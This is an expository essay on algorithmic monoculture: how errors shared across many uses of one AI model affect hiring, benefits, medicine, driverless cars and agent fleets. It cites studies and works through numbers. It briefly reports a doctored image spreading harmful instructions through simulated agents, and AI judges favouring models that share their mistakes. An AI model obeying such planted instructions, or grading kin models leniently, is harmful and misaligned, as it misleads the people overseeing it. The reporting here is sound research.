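This remedy would work well for the ten employers. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, with no overlap between the two groups, and each employer tosses a coin to choose a model. Now 40% of qualified applicants risk rejection, but each of them has only a one in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten employers. The share of qualified applicants rejected everywhere falls from 20% to about 0.04%, while the average error rate stays at 20%. The coin toss would not help if both models rejected the same people.

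Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would keep excluding the same people, because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. They add that separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, but not B. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is rejected again. Their first argument is convincing for features that people can change, but not for fixed ones, such as having graduated from Williams.

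Creel and Hellman's argument is a reason for the state to restrict how much of a field one model may cover, as they recommend, but not to demand a higher score on an accuracy test. It gives an applicant little to use against one company, because on their account no single employer has wronged anybody.

### Better advice and worse hires

Employers can also lose by sharing an algorithm, even if it gives each of them better advice than they had before. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Both firms value the candidates alike, but neither can observe their quality directly. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The two evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate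 still available. "Social welfare" in this model means the total quality of the people hired, and it leaves out how the applicants feel about the result.

A small case shows how the better algorithm can do harm. Let three candidates be worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, gives each possible ranking the probability

φ^(−d) / Z

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ (phi) measures accuracy, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, a human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The expected quality of the people hired is then:

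| Advice the firms use | First person hired | Second person hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate humans | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| One human and the algorithm | 1.453 | 1.056 | 2.509 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.478 | 1.000 | 2.478 |

When both firms switch from humans to the algorithm, the first hire improves by 0.049 but the second gets worse by 0.054. A second firm that has its own ranking often picks up a good candidate whom the first overlooked, but with a shared ranking it takes the runner-up from a list that may already have been wrong. As a result, the best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both firms use humans.

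Each firm still has good reason to choose the algorithm. If its rival uses a human, switching raises the expected quality of its own hire from 1.241 to 1.282. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 1.227 to 1.239. Both firms therefore switch, and the expected quality of each firm's hire falls from 1.241 to 1.239. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

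They prove that this can happen whenever rankings have two properties. When two equally accurate, independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always has both properties, but other standard models don't. In the Plackett–Luce model, for example, removing one candidate leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, so a second, equally accurate ranking adds nothing.

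The losses in these examples are small, and the conditions for them can be narrow. In the three-candidate case, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is less accurate, at least one firm does better by using its human some of the time. If it is more accurate, the firms do better sharing it than using two humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

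Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the model, firms that each pursue their own interest always achieve at least half the best possible total. The proof requires that no candidate has negative value and that every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. An AI model with a systematic error, the kind of fault that worries critics most, breaks the second requirement for the people it misjudges. The guarantee weakens as such errors grow and disappears in the extreme case.

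*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that total welfare can improve drastically if firms that share a ranking respond to it strategically instead of following it. For example, a firm that knows its rivals will all pursue the top candidate can interview someone ranked lower.

The case against employers sharing an algorithm gets stronger as the number of employers grows. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that when many firms assess applicants independently, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm's assessment is poor, provided that wildly mistaken scores are rare. An applicant needs only one high score to get an offer, and the highest of many scores is a good guide to quality. When firms share an algorithm, adding more firms doesn't correct its mistakes, so the same number of people miss out but more of them deserved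 a job. However, everyone hired under the shared algorithm gets their first choice, because all the firms want the same people. A regulator who cares mainly about the average successful applicant might therefore prefer the shared algorithm.

### When harm grows faster than the number of errors

Correlation between errors changes the expected harm only if the damage from each error depends on how many others there are. It raises the expected harm when the hundredth error does more damage than the first. Suppose, for example, that the harm in a year is proportional to the square of the number of errors. The expected harm is then proportional to the square of the average number plus the variance, and correlation increases the variance. In the benefits office, with an average of 200 errors, the expected harm is almost six times as high when the standard deviation is 443 as when it is 14.

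More realistically, suppose the appeals office has a fixed number of staff and can hear 250 appeals a year, and everyone whom the benefits office wrongly refuses appeals. If the errors are independent, the appeals office can almost always hear every case. With the hundred clerks whose individual error rates nobody knows, about four people a year go unheard on average. With a single model whose error rate is equally uncertain, the average is about 120. Most models would cause no backlog, but roughly one in five would make more errors than the appeals office could handle, and some would make thousands.

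Correlation makes less difference if the appeals office is already overloaded. If it could hear only 100 cases a year, it would leave 100 people unheard each year with independent errors and an average of about 158 with the single model. These figures also apply only if staff must hear every appeal separately. If they can find the fault and reverse all the affected decisions at once, a large batch of identical errors may take less work than a small batch of different ones.

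Hospitals can face the same problem when they take one another's patients. Suppose five hospitals each have a triage system that is unusable on 1% of days, and the region can manage if only one hospital is turning patients away. If the systems fail independently, two or more are down on about one day in a thousand. If all five depend on one model, they fail together on one day in a hundred, and there is no neighbour to take the patients. The region loses the same number of hospital-days on average either way, but with the shared model it has about ten times as many days when it cannot manage.

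Bank regulators faced this problem before AI. A bank that spreads its money over many assets is less likely to fail, but *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, by Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and others, examines what happens when many banks spread their money in similar ways, so that one shock can hit them all. *A plan for better banking* (Harvard Gazette, 2011) summarises their work as showing that making each bank safer may make the whole financial system more dangerous. A regulator who gives extra weight to several banks failing at once may therefore want them to hold different assets, even if some banks become individually riskier. The equivalent for AI would be to accept a slightly less accurate model at some institutions so that they don't all fail together. This makes sense only where a joint failure would do much more harm than the same failures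 would do separately.

### Many agents and one trigger

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or placing orders. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only wealthy organisations can afford to build the leading ones. Those agents would share weaknesses.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance per day of deleting a customer's records by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the company loses about one customer's records a day, and staff who can restore five customers' records a day will almost always keep up. But if the mistake has a single trigger, such as an unusual date that every agent misreads, there may be no deletions for years until all 1,000 agents delete records on the same day, which would take staff 200 days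 to restore. The average number of deletions is the same in both cases, so testing one agent for its average error rate would not show which case the company faces.

Errors can also spread from agent to agent without a common trigger. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. In their own experiment, they had GPT-3.5, a much older model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles and tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Using different models might protect against a shared trigger but would not necessarily stop errors from building up along a chain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for insurers, between a flaw in one supplier's model, an outside event that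 hits many systems, and trouble that arises when agents interact.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents act on the same information. They simulated a market for one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and then fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Replacing noise traders with models brought the price closer to the true value, so acting alike helped when the information was right. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

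The result supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The market was very simple, and the comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate. The researchers also did not test a market in which each model received different false information, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the models all being misled in the same way. It does show that a group of agents can improve a market in ordinary conditions and still do badly when the information they share is false.

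Markets may also correct some shared mistakes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines freight markets in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do. The agents' initial agreement is as extreme as earlier theories predict, but how long it lasts depends on the market's institutions. A carrier that every agent avoids can cut its prices, but a person refused by every benefits office has nothing similar to offer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises another case without a price, in which content monitoring systems all make the same mistakes about what speech to allow. An author wrongly blocked by one platform can publish on another, unless every platform makes the same mistake.

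Irreversible harm strengthens the case for stricter limits mainly because errors made together leave less time to intervene. If a faulty dosing model makes ten fatal errors over a year, doctors may stop using it after the first death, but if it makes all ten in one night, they may find out too late to save the other patients. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, and asks whether a fleet of agents could exceed what an institution can tolerate even though each agent looks acceptable alone.

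Hammond and colleagues suggest diversifying the underlying models, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. A company that moved 50 of its 1,000 agents to a new model first would limit the damage to 50 customers if the trigger appeared during the trial. But a trigger that appears once every few years would probably not show up in a trial of a few weeks, and the company might then move the other 950 agents to the faulty model.

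## The case that average accuracy should decide

When a limit keeps a model out of use, people make the decisions instead. If they make more mistakes than the model would, the limit causes harm, though its victims will probably never know that a better system was available. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that public agencies should ask which works better, "human algorithms or digital ones", rather than whether the digital ones are perfect. They recommend deciding case by case and looking for a demonstrable improvement. On the strongest version of this view, an agency that finds such an improvement should adopt the system even if its remaining errors are all alike.

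### Adding up separate harms

Let X₁ be 1 if the first decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, let p₁ be the probability that it is wrong, and let h₁ be the harm a wrong decision would do. With n decisions, the expected total harm is

E[h₁X₁ + … + hₙXₙ] = h₁p₁ + … + hₙpₙ

The correlation between errors does not appear on the right-hand side, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Correlation changes only the spread of the sum, as it does for the number of errors.

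Suppose the clerks in the benefits office wrongly refuse 3% of 10,000 claimants a year, and the office expects its model to wrongly refuse 2%. The model would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a year on average. If the office is as unsure of the model's error rate as before, with a correlation of 0.1, the model will do worse than the clerks about 18% of the time, and sometimes much worse. But the 2% average already includes those bad outcomes. An official who rejects the model because of them accepts an average of 100 extra wrongful refusals a year to make the number more predictable. A claimant who cares only about her own case should prefer the model, since her risk falls from 3% to 2% whatever happens to everyone else.

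A government that makes many such choices also has less reason to worry about any one of them. If 50 offices each adopt a separately built model, the standard deviation of the average number of errors per office falls from 443 to about 63, but this reduction disappears if all 50 buy the same model.

The argument assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from each error, so it does not cover cases in which harm grows faster than the number of errors. It also requires weighting each error by the harm it does, so "average accuracy" is shorthand for average harm. If the clerks' 300 errors cost claimants $500 each and the model's 200 errors cost $900 each, the model is more accurate but does $30,000 more damage.

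### Bias and noise

The comparison with people also changes when their errors are correlated. Hedden and Raghavan point to research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Employers who have never met can therefore reject the same person for the same bad reason. In the benefits office, where the clerks wrongly refuse 3% of claimants, a correlation of just 0.01 across all their decisions would raise the standard deviation of the number of wrongful refusals from about 17 to about 171.

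Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, separate this kind of shared error from scatter. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* they describe teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bullseye, so anyone can predict roughly where the next one will go. A noisy team's shots land all over the target. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variation around that average. If overall error is the average of the squared misses, then

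overall error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. Judges impose 27 months on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and an algorithm always recommends 30. The judges' mean squared error is 3² + 12² = 153, and the algorithm's is 6² = 36, even though the algorithm has twice the bias. The judges' lenient sentences lower their average but don't help the people who got harsh ones.

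getAbstract's *You’ve Got a “Noise” Problem and You Don’t Even Know It* retells a real case from the book. Two men with no criminal record cashed counterfeit cheques for similar amounts. One judge sentenced the first man to 15 years, and another gave the second 30 days. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable, so that the same case always gets the same sentence. A defendant has no claim to a lenient judge, but he can fairly object if his punishment depends on which judge was free that day. Removing noise meets that objection even if the common sentence is somewhat wrong.

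Equal treatment is a real gain, but the algorithm does not make everybody better off. If the judges' sentences in the example follow a bell curve, about 60% of defendants would get a longer sentence from the algorithm, including those who would have drawn a lenient judge. Total time in prison would also rise.

Creel and Hellman want employers to choose between models at random, which adds the variation that Kahneman and colleagues want to remove. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because job applicants, unlike most defendants, can try elsewhere. The case for consistency is therefore stronger where one institution decides once than where people can apply to many.

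Judges also share errors. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses a study that compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The judges did worst with the highest-risk defendants because they gave too much weight to the current charge. By the study's estimate, the strictest judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. That figure is partly a projection, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. It still suggests that replacing many judges with one algorithm can reduce shared error as well as noise.

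Language models that sample their answers bring back some of the noise that other software removes. Removing noise also does not remove bias. Sunstein warns in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs, or the outcome it predicts, already reflect discrimination.

### Correcting the algorithm

A constant error is easy to remove once someone has measured it. In the sentencing example, subtracting six months from every recommendation would reduce the algorithm's error to zero. Subtracting three months from every judge's sentence would remove the judges' bias but leave the noise, so their error would fall only from 153 to 144.

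In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) supports a similar point with two of his own studies. In the first, from 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés, half of them with distinctively Black names. Applicants with white names got 50% more calls for interviews. The researchers spent months collecting job advertisements daily, faxing a résumé for each one and setting up voicemail numbers. They found discrimination on average but could not tell which firms were responsible. Changing the people would have been harder still, since training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best.

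The second study examined an algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care and affected roughly a hundred million people in the United States. The algorithm used spending on a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, it underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who got extra care. Mullainathan and his co-authors found the bias by running statistics on the algorithm's output. They then built a prototype that corrected it, and so did the manufacturer.

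If an algorithm can be corrected faster than people can, it can start out worse than they are and still do less harm overall. Suppose it causes twice as much harm per year as the people it replaces, but engineers remove the fault after two years, while the human bias would have lasted ten. The algorithm then does as much harm as the people would have done in four years. It would do more harm than they would have in ten years only if its fault lasted more than five.

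That calculation depends on someone checking algorithms for faults. Mullainathan made his optimism conditional on "proper regulation", which he said the United States lacked. He wanted companies to store the data they use to build and test algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Whether anyone finds and corrects such faults sooner in practice is a separate, factual question. The health algorithm also shows the harm that can result when nobody checks, because one engineering choice distorted care on a scale no single prejudiced doctor could match.

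### One score or many

The comparison is harder when many institutions choose among the same people, because the accuracy of each decision can differ from the accuracy of the final result. Peng and Garg model a job market with fewer places than applicants. Each applicant has a true value, v, that all firms would agree on if they could see it. A firm sees only a score, v + X, where X is a random error. An applicant's error is the same at every firm if the firms share an algorithm, but is drawn anew for each firm if they assess applicants separately.

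Each applicant has their own random preferences among firms. The market settles when no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they already have. Because the firms are alike in size and popularity, they all end up with the same pass mark, and applicants take their favourite job among the firms where they reach it. Applicants therefore get a job if their highest score reaches the pass mark.

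The pass mark drives the results. The number of jobs is fixed, so when applicants get many independent scores, and therefore many chances of a lucky one, the mark has to rise. In one of Peng and Garg's set-ups there are 25 firms and jobs for half the applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The pass mark is 0.5 with a shared algorithm and about 0.96 with separate assessments. An applicant's chances are then:

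| True value | Shared algorithm: any job | Shared algorithm: first choice | Separate assessments: any job | Separate assessments: first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | nearly 100% | 44% |

The shared algorithm helps the applicant at 0.4, who would otherwise have no chance. It gives the applicant at 0.6 a much better chance of her favourite job but a 40% risk of getting no job. Whether she is better off depends on how much she fears unemployment. The firms do worse, since the average value of the people they hire falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

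That is a problem for anyone who would judge systems by the accuracy of single decisions, because each score in the example is equally accurate under both arrangements. The shared algorithm's errors would have to be about an eighth as large to match the separate assessments. But that figure assumes that the firms' errors are independent. If half the variance of each firm's error came from a prejudice that all the firms shared, extra scores could not cancel that half, and the shared algorithm's errors would need to be only about 30% smaller. The comparison may therefore depend more on how similar human errors are than on how accurate the algorithm is.

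Whether independent assessors do better than a single shared score also depends on how their errors are distributed. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, examine errors with a long tail, meaning that wildly mistaken scores are not especially rare. With enough independent assessors, almost any applicant can then get one extremely high score, and in the limit everyone has the same chance of a place, whatever their ability. A single shared score would still partly reflect ability.

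Separate assessments also favour people who can apply widely. In the 25-firm example, if an applicant with a value of 0.6 applied to only five firms, her chance of a job would fall from 98% to 53%. With the shared algorithm it would stay at 60%. In US college admissions, one application can cost up to $100. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

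A shared system can itself create inequality if it scores some groups more consistently than others. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more correlation between firms' rankings makes the outcome more efficient for applicants, but that a difference in correlation between two groups may increase inequality between them. A group whose scores vary more from firm to firm has more chances to get a high score.

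Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the firms' separate assessments into one shared score. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose slightly better candidates than the firms did separately, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. They doubt this is practical, because someone would have to collect every firm's assessment.

Hedden and Raghavan also develop what they consider perhaps the most compelling objection to sharing an algorithm. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best now may never gather the evidence that it undervalues someone. Separate systems are unlikely to all stop selecting the same good type of candidate, but one such mistake in a shared system excludes that type everywhere the system is used. Current accuracy figures don't include that loss. Deliberate experiments can reduce it, and Hedden and Raghavan note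 that most large online platforms already run them.

### The price of waiting

Some of the best evidence for deploying AI on the basis of average results comes from medicine. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI helped radiologists. Ordinary screening found 73.8% of cancers and AI-supported screening found 80.5%, with the same rate of false alarms. If those rates hold elsewhere, a health service that delays using AI to investigate whether its remaining misses have a common cause will meanwhile miss about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers at screening. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. The trial also provides little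 evidence about what might happen after a faulty update.

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two policies for the United States. Under one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. Under the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early policy saves 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run, though not always in the short run.

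Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers, warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of any outcome. A fault that struck many cars at once would make such a backlash more likely. On RAND's figures, however, early release would still be expected to save more lives than late release unless it had more than about a 47% chance of causing a backlash that eliminated its entire benefit, assuming that late release carried no such risk.

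Waymo, the largest US driverless taxi operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo did the comparison itself, and the human figure includes an estimate for crashes not reported to the police. Without that estimate, the human rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's.

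A regulator can use these figures to compare the harm from delay with the risk of a shared fault. Suppose it considers taking the cars off the road for a year to look for a fault that could affect all of them. Waymo has said that it drives over 4 million miles a week, so human drivers would have to cover about 208 million extra miles. Given the difference between the two crash rates, that would mean about 645 more injury crashes.

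Suppose the hidden fault would cause every car to crash and injure someone on the same day. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some had entered closed freeway construction zones, in 13 incidents without a crash or injury. In a fleet that size, the fault would cause 3,871 injury crashes. The pause would prevent more injury crashes than it caused only if there were more than a one-in-six chance that such a fault existed and the search would find it. For a fault that made one car in ten crash, the pause would do more harm than good even if the fault were certain to exist.

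Three changes could reverse the result:

- If every crash in the mass failure caused a serious injury, the right comparison would be with serious crashes. Waymo's rate is 0.01 per million miles and the human rate is 0.21, so the pause would cause only about 42 of them. A chance of about one in 90 would then justify it.
- If the fault would otherwise stay hidden until the fleet was ten times as large, it would cause ten times as many crashes. Pausing the present, smaller fleet would then be worthwhile at a chance of about one in 60, even counting all injury crashes alike.
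- If most passengers would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a train, the pause would not put many human drivers on the road. Zipper (2026) is sceptical of the claim that regulations slowing driverless cars cost lives. On Waymo's figures, though, the saving in injury crashes would disappear only if about 82% of its miles replaced no human driving, assuming that the alternatives caused no injuries.

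## How far AI errors are in fact shared

The case for stricter limits depends on how often AI systems make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured shared errors among language models mostly with test questions, fictitious résumés and small programs.

Most of these studies give the same case to two models, or to one model twice, and check whether both answers are wrong. They therefore measure the correlation between two answers to the same case, which determines how useful a second opinion is. The benefits office involves a different correlation, between decisions about different claimants, which they do not measure.

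### One model and 361,000 résumés

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single model treats groups of people differently in a consistent way. The researchers generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drew the work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, and randomly assigned each applicant a name that suggested a race and a sex. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then scored every résumé from 0 to 100. Because the names were assigned at random, any consistent gap between groups had to come from the model's response to them. This appears to be the study that Kim and Eisler cite to show that a language model's disparities are stable.

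Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 of a point higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Gaps this small can still matter near a pass mark. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get an interview. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to get one than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

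The pattern held in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and when the researchers added a full job advertisement to the instructions. They also repeated their analysis 500 times, each on a random fifth of the résumés, and the advantage for Black women exceeded 0.2 of a point in more than 99% of the repetitions. This rules out a few odd résumés as the cause of the result. But the repetitions reused scores the model had already given, so they do not show whether it would give the same résumé the same score on a second run.

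The 2025 version by An and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* covers five models from four developers. All five favoured women and most scored Black men below white men, though the size of the gaps varied, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). In a separate experiment, reported in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women, but those models slightly favoured non-White candidates too. The researchers suspect the cause is the last stage of training, in which developers try to correct bias.

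Models shared a bias much more clearly on another task, labelling texts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million judgments from 19 models. Eighteen of the models rated texts as more aggressive if they contained names associated with Black people. An employer or website that switched to another supplier would probably have kept that bias.

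Models that share a bias do not necessarily fail the same individuals. Suppose two models judge applicants independently, except that each passes 35% of white men and 33.6% of Black men, the gap An and colleagues found. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation between the models' decisions is about 0.0002. Such a bias might matter a great deal to a court comparing groups, but it would hardly affect how often both models make the same error about one applicant.

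### Different models, same wrong answers

Finding out whether models fail on the same cases requires comparing their individual answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this with multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University (HELM) and the other by HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

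How often two models would choose the same wrong answer by chance depends on the number of options. A HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, so a chance match is much less likely.

| | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
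| Same wrong answer, expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy | 14 points | 5 points |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above the mean, and each increase assumes that the pair is otherwise typical. On HuggingFace, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. Almost every pair exceeded the chance baseline. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

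The HELM results are discouraging for an organisation that wants an independent second opinion. Choosing a second model from a different company lowers the agreement on wrong answers by only about two points, and choosing two very accurate models raises it by far more.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. Test writers often include a tempting wrong answer, and people who have never met would choose it too. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figure, because two good models that both give the true answer then count as making the same error. Both effects probably grow with accuracy, since the questions a better model still misses are mostly trick questions and faulty ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and so attract better models.

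Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% and would make the same mistake on 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are 51% and 49% sure of the same answer do not count as opposites.

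Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and common ownership cannot explain it because the comparison excluded pairs from the same developer.

The same study shows how shared mistakes can undermine AI systems that check one another. Nine models marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. After allowing for accuracy, the researchers found that the nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One of them, a large Qwen model, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers knew the answers, the small Qwen model had scored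 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Failing the same person

Many decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, have only two possible answers, so two models that both get one wrong must give the same wrong answer. The important measure for borrowers is therefore how often lenders' models fail on the same application. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard figures don't measure this, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

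*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes between two models failing together and giving the same wrong answer. Its measure multiplies the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the chance that their wrong answers then match. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases and at least one is wrong on 36%, so both are wrong in 11% of the cases where at least one is. If both are wrong on 12% of cases, that share rises to 43%. Under either assumption, their answers could match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

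Tieman and Markou also looked for predictors of shared failures among 38 models on ten sets of test questions. They compared the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts by compressing the texts together, which works better when the texts have similar patterns. Pairs of models with less similar patterns shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. After allowing for these patterns, they found that differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared failures. Two models can therefore give quite different answers to open-ended prompts and still fail on the same test questions.

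Kim and colleagues came closer to a real decision with a hiring simulation, in which 20 models rated 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Up to 20 firms filled the same kind of vacancy, and each interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If every firm uses the same model, 75% of applicants necessarily get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, still far above the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random.

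Some applicants suited the job badly and every accurate firm should have turned them down, so that 20% is not an error rate. To isolate errors, the researchers rated 450 of the pairings and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two typical models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates shared AI error, because if a human rater was unusually harsh on one applicant, both models would appear too generous to that applicant even if they were right.

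The simulation also gives some support to judging systems by accuracy. When each firm could hire only one person, the firms did best with the latest models from each company, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models. A regulator that required firms to use dissimilar models could therefore make hiring worse if those models were less accurate.

### What ten copies are worth

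Error correlations are easier to interpret as an effective number of independent judges. Suppose N judges estimate the same thing, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²[1 + (N−1)ρ] / N

With M independent judges, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

M = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

The bracket also multiplies the variance of the number of errors in the benefits office. Ten judges are worth ten independent judges if ρ is 0, but only one if ρ is 1. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two independent ones.

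*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to copies of one model, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, where participants bet on which of two answers is right and the price serves as the group's forecast. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.696. The formula therefore gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.696), or 1.38, which matches the paper's reported value of about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, a million copies would be worth only 1.44.

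The market results fit that prediction. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right on 66% to 70% of questions, compared with 70% for a single copy. Begin and colleagues write that the ten-copy market failed to match the single copy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that adding copies did not help.

The study also includes repeated runs, which An and colleagues' experiment lacked. When the same model answered the questions several times, the error correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for a model from the French company Mistral. Asking a model again is therefore a weak check on its first answer. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, which would make ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

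These numbers depend on both how a developer trains a model and how a user runs it. Users can make a model's answers more random, which lowered Llama's correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Preference optimisation, a training step that teaches a model to favour the answers people like, raised the correlation in two versions of a model called Tulu 3, from 0.56 to 0.80 in the first and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the second. It also raised the second version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so skipping the step to get more varied errors could make a model less accurate.

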